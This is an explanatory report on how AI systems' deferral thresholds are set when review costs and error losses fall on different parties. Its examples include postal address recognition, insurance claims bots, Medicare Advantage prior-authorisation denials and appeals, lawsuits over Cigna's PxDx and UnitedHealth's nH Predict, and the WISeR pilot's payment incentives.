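# Who pays when AI defers to a human, and how that affects reliability

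## How a deferral threshold is set and who bears its costs

Deferral is when an AI system passes a case to a human for a decision or advice. It is common where software makes many similar judgements, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, whether to remove a video or whether a driverless car can safely pull around an obstacle. The system decides the cases in which its confidence is high, and people handle the rest. Engineers have studied this arrangement since the 1950s, mainly as a question of accuracy, but it also involves money. The party that chooses how often to defer may bear only part of the expense of human review, and only part of the harm when the system decides alone and is wrong. That party has reason to defer too rarely if reviews cost it a lot and errors cost it little, and too often if the reverse is true.

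### Letters that machines cannot read

The United States Postal Service has worked this way since 1994. Machines in its sorting plants read the address on each envelope. When they can't read cursive or poor handwriting, a digital image of the envelope goes to a Remote Encoding Center, where a worker called a keyer types in the missing information. Holli Apodaca, a supervisor at the centre in Salt Lake City, says in the service's employee news that keyers process about 900 images an hour, spending around 3.5 seconds on each. The network once had 55 centres and about 32,000 keyers, according to The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' union magazine. It is now much smaller, which Postal Times, a postal news site, attributes to fewer handwritten letters and better character recognition. The site reports that a staff of more than 730 handles about 2.3 million images a day.

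This example illustrates most of the subject's terms. The system gives each best guess at an address a confidence, which is an estimate of the chance that the guess is right. The threshold is the confidence the system must reach to decide alone, so a lower threshold means fewer deferrals. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides without a human. As character recognition improved, coverage rose and most of the centres became unnecessary. Residual errors are the mistakes that remain, such as letters that go to the wrong house because the machine was confident and wrong or because the keyer misread the image.

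Review cost is the cost of having a human handle one deferred case. It is mainly labour. At $45 an hour (an invented figure), a keyer who handled 900 images an hour would cost five cents per image. Error loss is the harm, in money terms, from one wrong decision, whoever suffers it. For a misrouted letter, it includes a second delivery trip and whatever the late arrival costs the person waiting. Delay cost is the cost of waiting for a human, whether to the person concerned or to bystanders. It is close to nothing for an envelope in a sorting plant but can be considerable for the traffic behind a stationary car. The Postal Service pays its keyers in full but bears only some of the loss from a misrouted letter.

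### From rejecting a case to handing it over

The mathematics also began with character recognition, for which C. K. Chow published a decision rule in 1957. His 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, relates the share of cases a system gets wrong to the share it declines to decide. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, describe Chow's rule as choosing a threshold t of at least one half and rejecting a case whenever the chance of error exceeds 1 − t. The relative costs of an error and a rejection determine t.

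*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown (2018)* expresses the tolerable error risk as a ratio. The numerator is the cost of rejecting a case minus the cost of deciding it correctly, and the denominator is the cost of a wrong decision minus the cost of a correct one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the tolerable risk is the rejection cost divided by the error cost. For example, if a rejection costs $6 and an error costs $200, the tolerable risk is 3% and the threshold is 0.97. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain the floor of one half for yes-or-no decisions in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. Guessing at random costs half as much as an error on average, so rejecting a case is not worthwhile if it costs more than that.

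An error is usually much worse than a deferral. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, give the example of a bank's telephone dialogue system. A misunderstanding may lead the system to cancel a customer's credit card, while declining to act only means transferring the customer to a human operator.

Chow's rule governs abstention, in which a system declines to decide a case, whether or not a human then takes it. The rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejected case and ignores what happens next. In most working systems a person then makes the decision, and that person is sometimes wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) includes the human's mistakes in the calculation and calls the result learning to defer. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the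 non-pigmented kind. Chow's rule would pass those cases to the doctor even if the doctor were worse at them, and the patient would then be better off with the model's uncertain decision. The paper also proves that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer, in which the human's expected loss is the same for every case.

Mozannar and Sontag showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) how to train a classifier together with a second function that chooses between the classifier and the expert. For a model that is already trained, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues state in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) that the best rule is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c, the penalty for calling the expert. A plain confidence threshold can depart from this rule when the expert is strong on some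 cases and weak on others. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), such a threshold is adequate when the second decision-maker is equally likely to err on every case.

### A threshold with the costs divided

Suppose a single party bears all the costs and the reviewer error rate is constant. If the system decides alone, the average cost is r L, where r is the risk that the system is wrong about the case (one minus its confidence) and L is the error loss. If it defers, the average cost is c + e L, where c is the review cost and e is the reviewer error rate, the share of deferred cases that the human gets wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a version of this comparison with different losses for missed dangers and false alarms.

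Dividing the costs takes two more numbers. Let b be the share of the review cost, and k the share of the error loss, that falls on whoever sets the threshold. For that party:

- deciding alone costs r k L;
- deferring costs b c + e k L.

Deferring is cheaper when r is greater than e + (b c)/(k L). In terms of confidence:

**threshold = 1 − e − (b c)/(k L)**

The share b falls below one when a customer, another company or the state pays for some of the human's time. The share k depends on contracts, liability law and how many customers leave after a mistake.

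The formula assumes that confidence is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the cases given 90% confidence turn out right. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is no longer appropriate when the scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are in practice. How much this matters varies. Yu and colleagues tested several rules on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They set the cost of a review at one unit, a false alarm at three and a missed warm day at 100. Chow's rule, applied to the model's own confidence, cost 0.416 units a day. A more elaborate estimate of error risk was slightly better at ranking the model's mistakes but cost 0.567. A simple threshold can therefore work well on familiar data. But when they moved the system to ten other river stations, a check for unfamiliar inputs flagged every day, and the only fallback was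 to defer everything. That was the lowest-cost policy at eight of the stations, and only if reviewers were assumed never to make mistakes or run out of time.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of hospital records and had each system state its confidence in each verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability with human help, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed about a quarter fewer reviews because its stated confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones, a difference that a buyer comparing only accuracy would have missed. Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and no threshold can separate cases that have the same stated confidence.

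A further assumption is that human and machine errors cost the same, but a machine error may cost more if courts or customers judge it more harshly. The reviewer's error rate, e, is also not really constant. Chatrath and colleagues note that the cases a selective policy sends to reviewers may be systematically harder than average, so a rate measured on ordinary cases can understate how often reviewers err on the deferred ones.

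### The same case under different bills

Suppose a review costs $6, an error causes a $200 loss and reviewers are wrong 2% of the time. A party that bears the full review cost and error loss should set the threshold at 1 − 0.02 − 6/200 = 0.95. If it pays for every review but bears only a quarter of the error loss, the last term becomes 6/50 and the threshold falls to 0.86. If it bears all of the error loss but only a third of the review cost, the last term becomes 2/200 and the threshold rises to 0.97.

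Suppose that each deferral also imposes a delay cost of $4 on other people. A deferral then costs $10, not counting reviewer errors, and the best threshold for everyone together is 1 − 0.02 − 10/200, or 0.93. A firm that bears every other cost but ignores the delay keeps its threshold at 0.95 and so defers too much.

A hypothetical batch of 1,000 cases illustrates how these settings affect reliability. The AI's confidence is 0.99 in 700 cases, 0.96 in 100, 0.94 in 100, 0.90 in 60 and 0.70 in 40.

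| Threshold | Who would choose it | Coverage | Expected residual errors | Review cost plus error loss | Same, plus delay cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | Pays for all review, bears a quarter of the error loss | 96% | 23.8 | $5,000 | $5,160 |
| 0.93 | Counts every cost, delay included | 90% | 19.0 | $4,400 | $4,800 |
| 0.95 | Bears all review cost and error loss, ignores delay | 80% | 15.0 | $4,200 | $5,000 |
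| 0.97 | Bears all error loss, a third of the review cost | 70% | 13.0 | $4,400 | $5,600 |

The most reliable setting in the table is not the cheapest for society, so a system that defers too much on cost grounds may well make fewer mistakes than one with the ideal threshold. But more deferral does not always make the system more reliable. Chatrath and colleagues write the reliability of the combined system as an average of the machine's success rate on the cases it keeps and the human's on the cases it passes on, each weighted by its share of cases. If the machine passed on all 1,000 cases, the humans would make 20 errors, more than in three of the four rows, because on the 700 easy cases a person errs 2% of the time and the machine only 1%. Yu and colleagues prove that deferring a group of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that group. For their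 river model, a reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time for deferral to break even.

### Deferring too little and too much

Only the ratio b/k enters the formula. Ignoring delay, a firm that bears a tenth of each cost picks 0.95, the same threshold as a firm that bears all of both. It has less reason, though, to spend money on a better model or better reviewers. When b/k is above one, the party in charge bears a larger share of review costs than of error costs and sets the threshold too low. When b/k is below one, it sets the threshold too high. Cost shifting, or making somebody else bear a cost, can therefore raise or lower the threshold, depending on which cost moves.

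In one case, the system's confidence is 0.90 and deciding alone carries an expected error loss of $20. Deferring costs $10, made up of $6 for the review and $4 for the reviewer's possible mistake, so it saves $10 overall. But the firm pays for the review and bears only a quarter of the error loss, so it expects to pay $5 if the system decides alone and $7 if it defers. It therefore keeps the case, which saves it $2 but leaves the other parties $12 worse off. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) calculates a break-even review cost, which is the error loss that deferral averts divided by the number of deferrals. Here it is $16 if one counts the whole loss and $4 if one counts only the firm's quarter, so a $6 review is worthwhile only by the first measure.

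For an example in the opposite direction, suppose a firm pays a third of the review cost for a case at 0.96. Deciding alone would cost the firm $8 and deferring would cost it $6, so it defers and saves $2. Whoever pays the other two thirds of the review loses $4.

With these numbers, deferring too little can do far more damage per case than deferring too much. Even if reviews were free to the firm, its threshold would stop at 0.98, where the human and the machine are equally good, and the worst unnecessary deferral would waste $6 plus any delay. But a firm that bears a sixteenth of the error loss sets its threshold at 0.50, which in a yes-or-no decision means it never defers, and each case it leaves to the machine at 0.50 confidence costs $90 more on average than a review would have. Deferring too much can still cost more in total, since most systems see many more nearly certain cases than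 doubtful ones.

Delay changes the share of the error loss that a firm must bear to choose the right threshold. With $4 of delay falling on others, a firm that pays for all its reviews would reach the right threshold of 0.93 only if it bore 60% of the error loss. The effect of ignoring the delay would then offset the effect of escaping the rest of the loss. Making that firm bear the entire error loss, with no other change, would raise its threshold to 0.95 and the total bill in the table from $4,800 to $5,000.

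### Two thresholds, and too few reviewers

Many systems sort cases by one score, such as the probability that a claim is valid or a post breaks a rule. Scores near either end of the scale indicate high confidence, so the system needs two thresholds. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) describe a system that automatically accepts cases above the upper threshold, automatically rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. If both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, the thresholds are equally far from 0.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which deferring carries a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the machine decides only above 0.8 or below 0.2.

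When one kind of error costs more than the other, the range of probabilities that calls for review is no longer symmetric. In the river example, if the reviewer never errs, Yu and colleagues' costs imply review of every day on which the chance of dangerous warmth is between 1% and about 67%. Missing a warm day costs so much that the system may declare a day safe without review only when that chance is below 1%.

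Unequal shares of the loss have a similar effect, and can determine which applicants get a human review. This example again uses a review that costs $6 and a $200 loss for each kind of error, and assumes for simplicity that the reviewer is never wrong. A firm that bears the full loss from wrong acceptances but only a quarter of the loss from wrong rejections will let its AI accept without review only when the probability that the applicant is in the right is above 0.97, which is the correct threshold. But it will let the AI reject without review whenever that probability is below 0.12, instead of the correct 0.03, so applicants with a one in ten chance of being in the right never reach a person.

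The formula applies only when there are enough reviewers for every case it selects. More often, an organisation has a fixed number of reviewers and must choose the best cases to send them. The simplest method, described by Hendrickx and colleagues, is to rank cases by confidence and defer the lowest fraction. Muric and Minton show that this is right when every mistake counts equally, so the cases with scores nearest 0.5 should be reviewed first. Where mistakes differ in cost, Yu and colleagues rank cases by the expected saving from review and stop when the saving reaches zero. They also prove that returns diminish as more cases are reviewed. In the batch of 1,000, reviewing a case at 0.70 saves $50, a case at 0.90 saves $10, a case at 0.94 saves $2, and a case at 0.96 loses $2.

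When a budget limits the number of reviews, the budget, rather than the review cost, sets the threshold. If reviewers can handle only 40 of those 1,000 cases, they take the ones at 0.70 and leave the 60 at 0.90 unreviewed, although each of those reviews would have saved $10. Whoever decides how many reviewers to hire therefore sets the threshold in practice, and the shares b and k affect that decision just as they affect the formula. The firm that bears a quarter of the error loss has no reason to hire anyone for the cases at 0.90. It could announce a threshold of 0.95 but hire only enough reviewers for a threshold of 0.86. The surplus cases would either go back to the machine or wait in a queue, where the delay cost of each case grows with the number ahead of it.

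## Insurance claims: automatic approvals, reviewed denials and appeals

An insurer that lets software pay small claims bears most of the costs in the formula, because it pays the adjusters who check claims and loses money whenever the software overpays. It therefore has good reason to set the threshold carefully for mistakes in the customer's favour, but much less reason to do so for mistakes against the customer. The difference matters most in health insurance, where one refusal can save an insurer thousands of dollars and a patient who wants it reviewed usually has to ask.

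### Claims that software pays at once

Lemonade, a New York company that sells renters, home, pet and car insurance, takes claims through a chatbot called AI Jim. According to Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US securities regulators for 2025, software handles roughly 55% of claims from start to finish. The fastest payments take two seconds. The bot passes a claim to a human adjuster if a fixed rule denies it the authority to settle the claim or if it detects a possible problem.

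Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q2 2026* (2026) puts the cost of handling claims at 5% of premiums, down from 13% in the third quarter of 2022 and below an industry average of about 9%. For pet insurance, Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* reports a fall from $44 per claim in 2021 to $14 in 2025. The $14 figure averages automated and human-handled claims, so it understates the cost of a review. If 55% of pet claims were automated and cost nothing to handle, each of the others would cost about $31.

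Insurance Journal (2025) quoted a letter in which Lemonade described claims handling as having become "a near fixed expense". If so, one more review costs very little while adjusters have spare time, but once they are busy, the extra claim has to wait. Lemonade warns investors that customer satisfaction and margins could suffer if its adjusters can't keep up with the claims that software doesn't settle.

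Cheap claims handling saves money only if payouts stay accurate. In the second quarter of 2026, claims and their handling together took 60% of Lemonade's premiums, so payouts alone took about 55%. Lemonade's handling cost was four percentage points below the industry average, so overpaying claims by a little over 7% would cancel that advantage.

Lemonade shares its overpayments with reinsurers, which take a share of an insurer's premiums and pay the same share of its claims. Reinsurers covered about 55% of its business until June 2025, about 20% for the following year, and have covered about 18% since July 2026. Lemonade's own share of an overpayment (k in the formula) has therefore risen from about 0.45 to 0.82. In the earlier example of a $6 review and a $200 error, that would raise the best threshold from 0.91 to 0.94. The real effect may be smaller, because reinsurers also pay Lemonade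 a commission that helps cover its expenses.

Even so, Lemonade reported higher rates of instant claims in pet and renters insurance in 2026. A better model is confident about more cases, so this could happen even with a stricter threshold. It's harder to tell whether the bot pays the right amounts. The cost of claims and handling fell from 73% of premiums in 2024 to 64% in 2025, which is evidence against widespread overpayment. But better pricing, milder weather or refusing valid claims would also lower that ratio.

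### Mistakes against the customer

AI Jim can decline a claim as quickly as it can pay one. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $200 claim keeps the $200, and it gains from the error unless the customer leaves, sues or complains to a regulator. Its share of the error loss can therefore be less than zero. A careful review costs the insurer the adjuster's time, plus the payout if the adjuster approves the claim.

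The threat of losing customers protects people with small claims. Lemonade made a gross profit of about $122 per customer in the year to June 2026, so losing someone who would have stayed for several years costs it more than it saves by refusing a $200 claim. But that loss is small compared with a $20,000 claim for fire damage, where the insurer has more to fear from a lawsuit than from losing the customer.

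Lemonade says that it tries to minimise its incentive to deny legitimate claims, partly by donating to charities that its customers choose. The donation for 2025 was small, at just over $2.1 million or about 0.2% of that year's premiums (Lemonade, 2026), and the board decides each time whether to donate. The annual report lists wrong denials as a risk that could lead to dissatisfied customers and legal action, but the heading of the section on faulty algorithms mentions only overpaid claims and badly chosen or badly priced policies.

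### Appeals that patients have to start

The largest public record of refusals and appeals comes from Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers to cover people, most of them over 65. The insurer receives a set amount for each member and, within limits, keeps what it doesn't spend on care. For many expensive services the insurer requires prior authorisation, so the doctor must get its approval before treatment. If the insurer refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal.

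*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports 52.8 million decisions in 2024. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, or about 470,000. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000, and upheld about 90,000. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million.

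In Medicare Advantage, a denied case gets a fresh review only if someone is willing and able to pursue it, whereas a mail-sorting machine sends an envelope to a human keyer when its reading is uncertain. A denial the insurer was nearly certain about may therefore be reviewed because the patient has a determined daughter, while a doubtful one is not reviewed because the patient is too ill to object.

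The burden of starting that review falls on the person who appeals, and most of it is time. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, doctors reported an average of 39 prior authorisation requests each per week, which took them and their staff 13 hours, or 20 minutes per request. Appeals take further time. Premier, which negotiates purchases for hospitals, put the average cost of contesting a denied claim at $43.84 in 2022 and $57.23 in 2023. Premier's members are hospitals, which benefit from a high estimate, and its figures cover many kinds of claims, not only disputes over prior authorisation.

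Denials also delay patients' care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) describes two reports by the US health department's Inspector General on post-acute care, the care patients need after leaving an ordinary hospital ward. An initial denial delayed this care by five to six days on average. Many members owe a daily charge while they wait in hospital, so a denial can add to their bill even if the insurer later approves the care.

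The cost of the paperwork can't be the whole reason that appeals are rare. Traditional Medicare, the government's own plan, pays an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, so a $57 appeal is worthwhile even if its chance of success is below 1%. Yet 82% of denials for these facilities went unchallenged. Some patients probably accept that the insurer is right, and others may not know they can appeal or can't wait for the answer. A hospital may also have less reason to prepare an appeal, since it doesn't receive the payment for the nursing stay.

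### Denials that nobody appealed

The 80.7% overturn rate covers only the denials that people chose to appeal. The data therefore don't support applying it to every denial and concluding that insurers wrongly refused more than three million requests. People are more likely to appeal if the doctor thinks the refusal is wrong, the records are good and the treatment is expensive. The requests behind the other denials may be weaker.

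Insurers reversed 9% of all denials on appeal. If everyone had appealed, that share would have stayed at 9% had every uncontested denial been correct, and risen to 98% had every one been wrong. Without an assumption about the uncontested denials, the true figure could be anywhere in that range, and the number of appeals alone can't narrow it.

The Inspector General's figures for three types of facility suggest how much the choice of cases may matter. The last column is the product of the two before it.

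| Facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Overturned, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals succeeded least often at the facilities where people appealed most often. This could be because people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal, though the facilities also treat different patients under different rules. The pattern doesn't hold for Kaiser's plans, which according to KFF had both the lowest appeal rate of any large insurer in 2024, at 1.6% of denials, and the lowest overturn rate, at 51%. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors and insurance staff may disagree less often.

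A reversal does not prove that the first decision was a mistake. The original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF notes that losing there damages the plan's star rating, a public measure of quality. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to concede them.

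Given these numbers, an insurer has little reason to check its denials more carefully. Of every 100 denials for skilled nursing, 18 are appealed, about 17 of those appeals succeed, and 83 denials stand. At $16,000 a stay, approving those 83 would have cost the insurer up to $1.3 million, minus whatever it spends on cheaper care instead. If a careful check showed that ten of them were wrong, the insurer would pay up to $160,000 more for care, plus the reviewers' wages.

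### The figures for 2025

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 rates of 7.7% and 80.7%, so they don't show that outcomes worsened for patients. The 2024 figures cover the whole programme and combine urgent and standard requests. The 2025 figures come from six large insurers with 69% of the members. Those insurers had to publish percentages but not counts, and their appeal rate covers only standard requests. Under government guidance, they were also supposed to include outside reviews in that rate, whereas the 2024 rate covers appeals to the insurer itself.

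The method of averaging alone could account for much of the apparent rise in denials. For 2025, KFF weighted each insurer's denial rate by its membership because it had no count of requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8% of requests, while Elevance received 3.0 per member and denied 4.2%, so both denied about 13 requests per 100 members. If the two had equal membership, the same decisions would give an average denial rate of 8.5% when weighted by members and 6.4% when weighted by requests.

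Neither set of figures shows which decisions software made or influenced. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI. Even those counts might not be enough to measure the technology's reliability, because an insurer could use software to recommend a refusal, have a doctor sign it and dispute whether the software had made the decision.

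### Human review in name only

This question is central to lawsuits against two large insurers. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that compares the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the combination doesn't match Cigna's list, the system prepares a denial for a company doctor to sign. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

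Doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, about a third of the time a postal keyer spends on an address. All 300,000 claims took 100 hours. If a doctor costs $150 an hour (an invented figure), each signature costs five cents. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours and cost $12.50 a claim.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that its doctors had not made the individual medical judgements that its policies promised. Cigna replied that PxDx is simple software for matching codes, contains no AI and helps the company pay for routine tests faster. It added that the check takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. However, a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay may still receive the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the legal claims and let others proceed.

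UnitedHealth faces a similar suit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care. The plaintiffs include the families of patients who have died. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). They also allege that the tool overrode doctors' judgement, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*.

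UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its Optum division said that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the suit had no merit (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

A guide can still determine the result if an employer expects staff to follow it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for their own judgement, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, but they could have extended some stays and shortened others if it applied to an average over many patients.

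The plaintiffs' best-known number, an error rate above 90% for the tool, is weaker evidence. Their original complaint based it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but also alleged that only about 0.2% of members appeal. On those figures, fewer than two in 1,000 denials were reversed, and the error rate assumes that the roughly 998 denials that were not appealed were wrong about as often as those that were.

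The case could produce better evidence. In February 2025 the judge allowed part of it to continue, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested. Some go back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*. The documents might show how often staff departed from the projection and what happened to them when they did. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14, 2026 to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action, so a trial of the main allegations is still some way off.

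In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs say that damages could include the amount members overpaid for their insurance, given the alleged misconduct. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that courts can't second-guess rates filed with a regulator, and the plaintiffs argue that it is too late to do so. If the plaintiffs' theory of damages succeeded, UnitedHealth could owe money to members who had never appealed a denial, which would raise its share of the loss from errors far more than losing individual appeals does.

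A reviewer who signs whatever the software proposes adds cost without removing any errors. An insurer may still find such a review well worth five cents, because a doctor's signature can satisfy a law or a contract and so protect the insurer from part of the loss from errors.

### Laws that require a clinician

California passed the best-known law against automated denials, SB 1120, in 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. Software may still approve a request by itself, and the law lets the insurer set the threshold for doing so.

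Other states have followed with different wording. A 2025 Texas law forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually and to exercise independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Federal rules largely displace these state laws in Medicare Advantage, and states generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves. According to KFF, those plans cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs.

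Requiring only a signature would probably change neither the cost nor the quality of review. Cigna's doctors were already signing the PxDx denials. Federal rules already required a doctor or other suitable professional to review medical denials in Medicare Advantage, and the dispute over nH Predict arose under those rules. California and Arizona require more than a signature, but to check whether insurers complied, a regulator would need records of how long reviewers spent, what they read and how often they disagreed with the software. The denial and appeal rates that KFF collected don't include this information, so they can't show whether the laws have worked.

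If regulators did enforce a real review, each denial would cost the insurer money. An insurer that had to spend $12.50 on a doctor's time would have no financial reason to refuse a $10 claim, and only a weak one to refuse a $20 claim. It would approve more cheap tests, including some that patients didn't need. The cost of review would make little difference to the decision on a $16,000 nursing stay. That decision would depend on whether the doctor was free to disagree, and the insurer that employs the doctor would still save money by wrongly denying the claim.

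After collecting detailed data from insurers, Massachusetts prohibited prior authorisation for a range of services, including physical therapy and, for cancer patients, radiology. Some of these services had many requests and high approval rates. A check that nearly always ends in approval prevents little spending but burdens doctors and patients every time.

Another approach is to make wrong denials more expensive for the insurer. The Inspector General has suggested that automatic independent review leads Medicare Advantage plans to examine appeals more closely. These plans overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. Neither of those markets has automatic independent review. The comparison is only suggestive, because the markets cover different patients and services,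 and UnitedHealth's Medicaid plans overturned 81% of appealed denials without such review. Even in Medicare Advantage, the independent reviewer sees a case only after someone has appealed and lost, so the 3.6 million uncontested denials of 2024 were never independently reviewed.

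## Medicare's WISeR pilot: reviewers paid from averted spending

On January 1, 2026, the government began the WISeR pilot in six states. Private technology companies review requests for certain treatments and receive a share of the savings when Medicare ends up not paying. Their software may approve a request without human help, but the companies earn nothing from approvals. They therefore have a financial stake in refusals, much like an insurer, which keeps the money it would have spent when it wrongly refuses care. The contractors that process claims for traditional Medicare have no such stake, because the government covers the cost of their reviews whatever they decide.

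### Where AI decides and where a clinician must

WISeR stands for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue the pilot through 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusions, keyhole surgery on arthritic knees and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose mostly elective treatments so that a delay would be less likely to endanger anyone.

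A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first. If the doctor treats first, Medicare holds back payment while the company examines the medical records. The company is supposed to answer an advance request within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) allows software to approve requests but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. California's law for private insurers divides the work similarly. When the patient has already had the treatment, a clinician reviews every claim, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. The software therefore decides a case alone only when it approves a request, and the companies can choose how confident it must be to do so.

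After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. The doctor can also go ahead with the treatment, in which case Medicare denies the claim and the doctor or patient can appeal. In Medicare Advantage a patient can appeal before treatment, but under WISeR someone must first risk the cost of the treatment.

### What a refusal earns

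Medicare's regular contractors recover the cost of their reviews, while the WISeR companies receive a share of "averted expenses", according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) bases the company's payment on a regional benchmark, usually the average amount Medicare paid over the previous year when a patient in that state had the treatment. CMS reduces this benchmark by the percentage of such claims that the regular contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since Medicare would have saved that money anyway. The company gets 25% of what is left, multiplied by 100%, 95% or 90% depending on its quality score.

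Let B be the benchmark, d the discount for earlier denials, q the quality multiplier, s the chance that a refusal stands and h the cost of the clinician's time. Then:

**expected gain from refusing = s × 0.25 × q × (1 − d) × B − h**

Suppose the benchmark is $2,000 (an invented figure), the discount is 3% and the company has a full quality score. The company earns $485 for a refusal that stands. At the 2024 Medicare Advantage rates (11.5% of denials appealed, 80.7% of those appeals successful), it would lose the payment on about 9% of refusals, so the average refusal would bring in $440. Half an hour of a clinician's time at $150 an hour costs $75, which leaves an expected gain of $365. The company also pays to process approvals but earns nothing from them, so it needs some refusals to cover its costs.

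On these numbers, the company's software would defer to clinicians less often than Medicare would want, because the company pays for the whole review but receives only about a quarter of the saving. A review costs the company $75 and brings in $440 if the clinician refuses the request, so it is worthwhile for the company only if the chance of a refusal is above 17%. The company would therefore let its software approve any request that is at least 83% likely to qualify. Medicare has the whole $2,000 at stake and would want a clinician to check any request with more than about a 4% chance of being unjustified.

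Once the clinician has read the file, the company has spent the $75 and can expect $440 from a refusal and nothing from an approval, whether or not the patient meets Medicare's criteria. The same contract can therefore lead to careless approvals by software and unjustified refusals by people. A salaried clinician with no target for refusals might not feel this pressure, so much of the effect depends on how each company manages its reviewers.

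Whether a clinician's half hour pays for itself also depends on the price of the treatment. On these assumptions, it would not if the benchmark were below about $340, even if a refusal were certain. For a $20,000 implant, a 2% chance of refusal would be enough to cover the clinician's time.

### Resubmissions, appeals and quality scores

The 9% figure probably overstates how often WISeR companies lose payments on appeal. A clinic can appeal only after it has treated the patient and Medicare has denied the claim, and before treatment it must warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay. Many clinics and patients will not want to take that risk.

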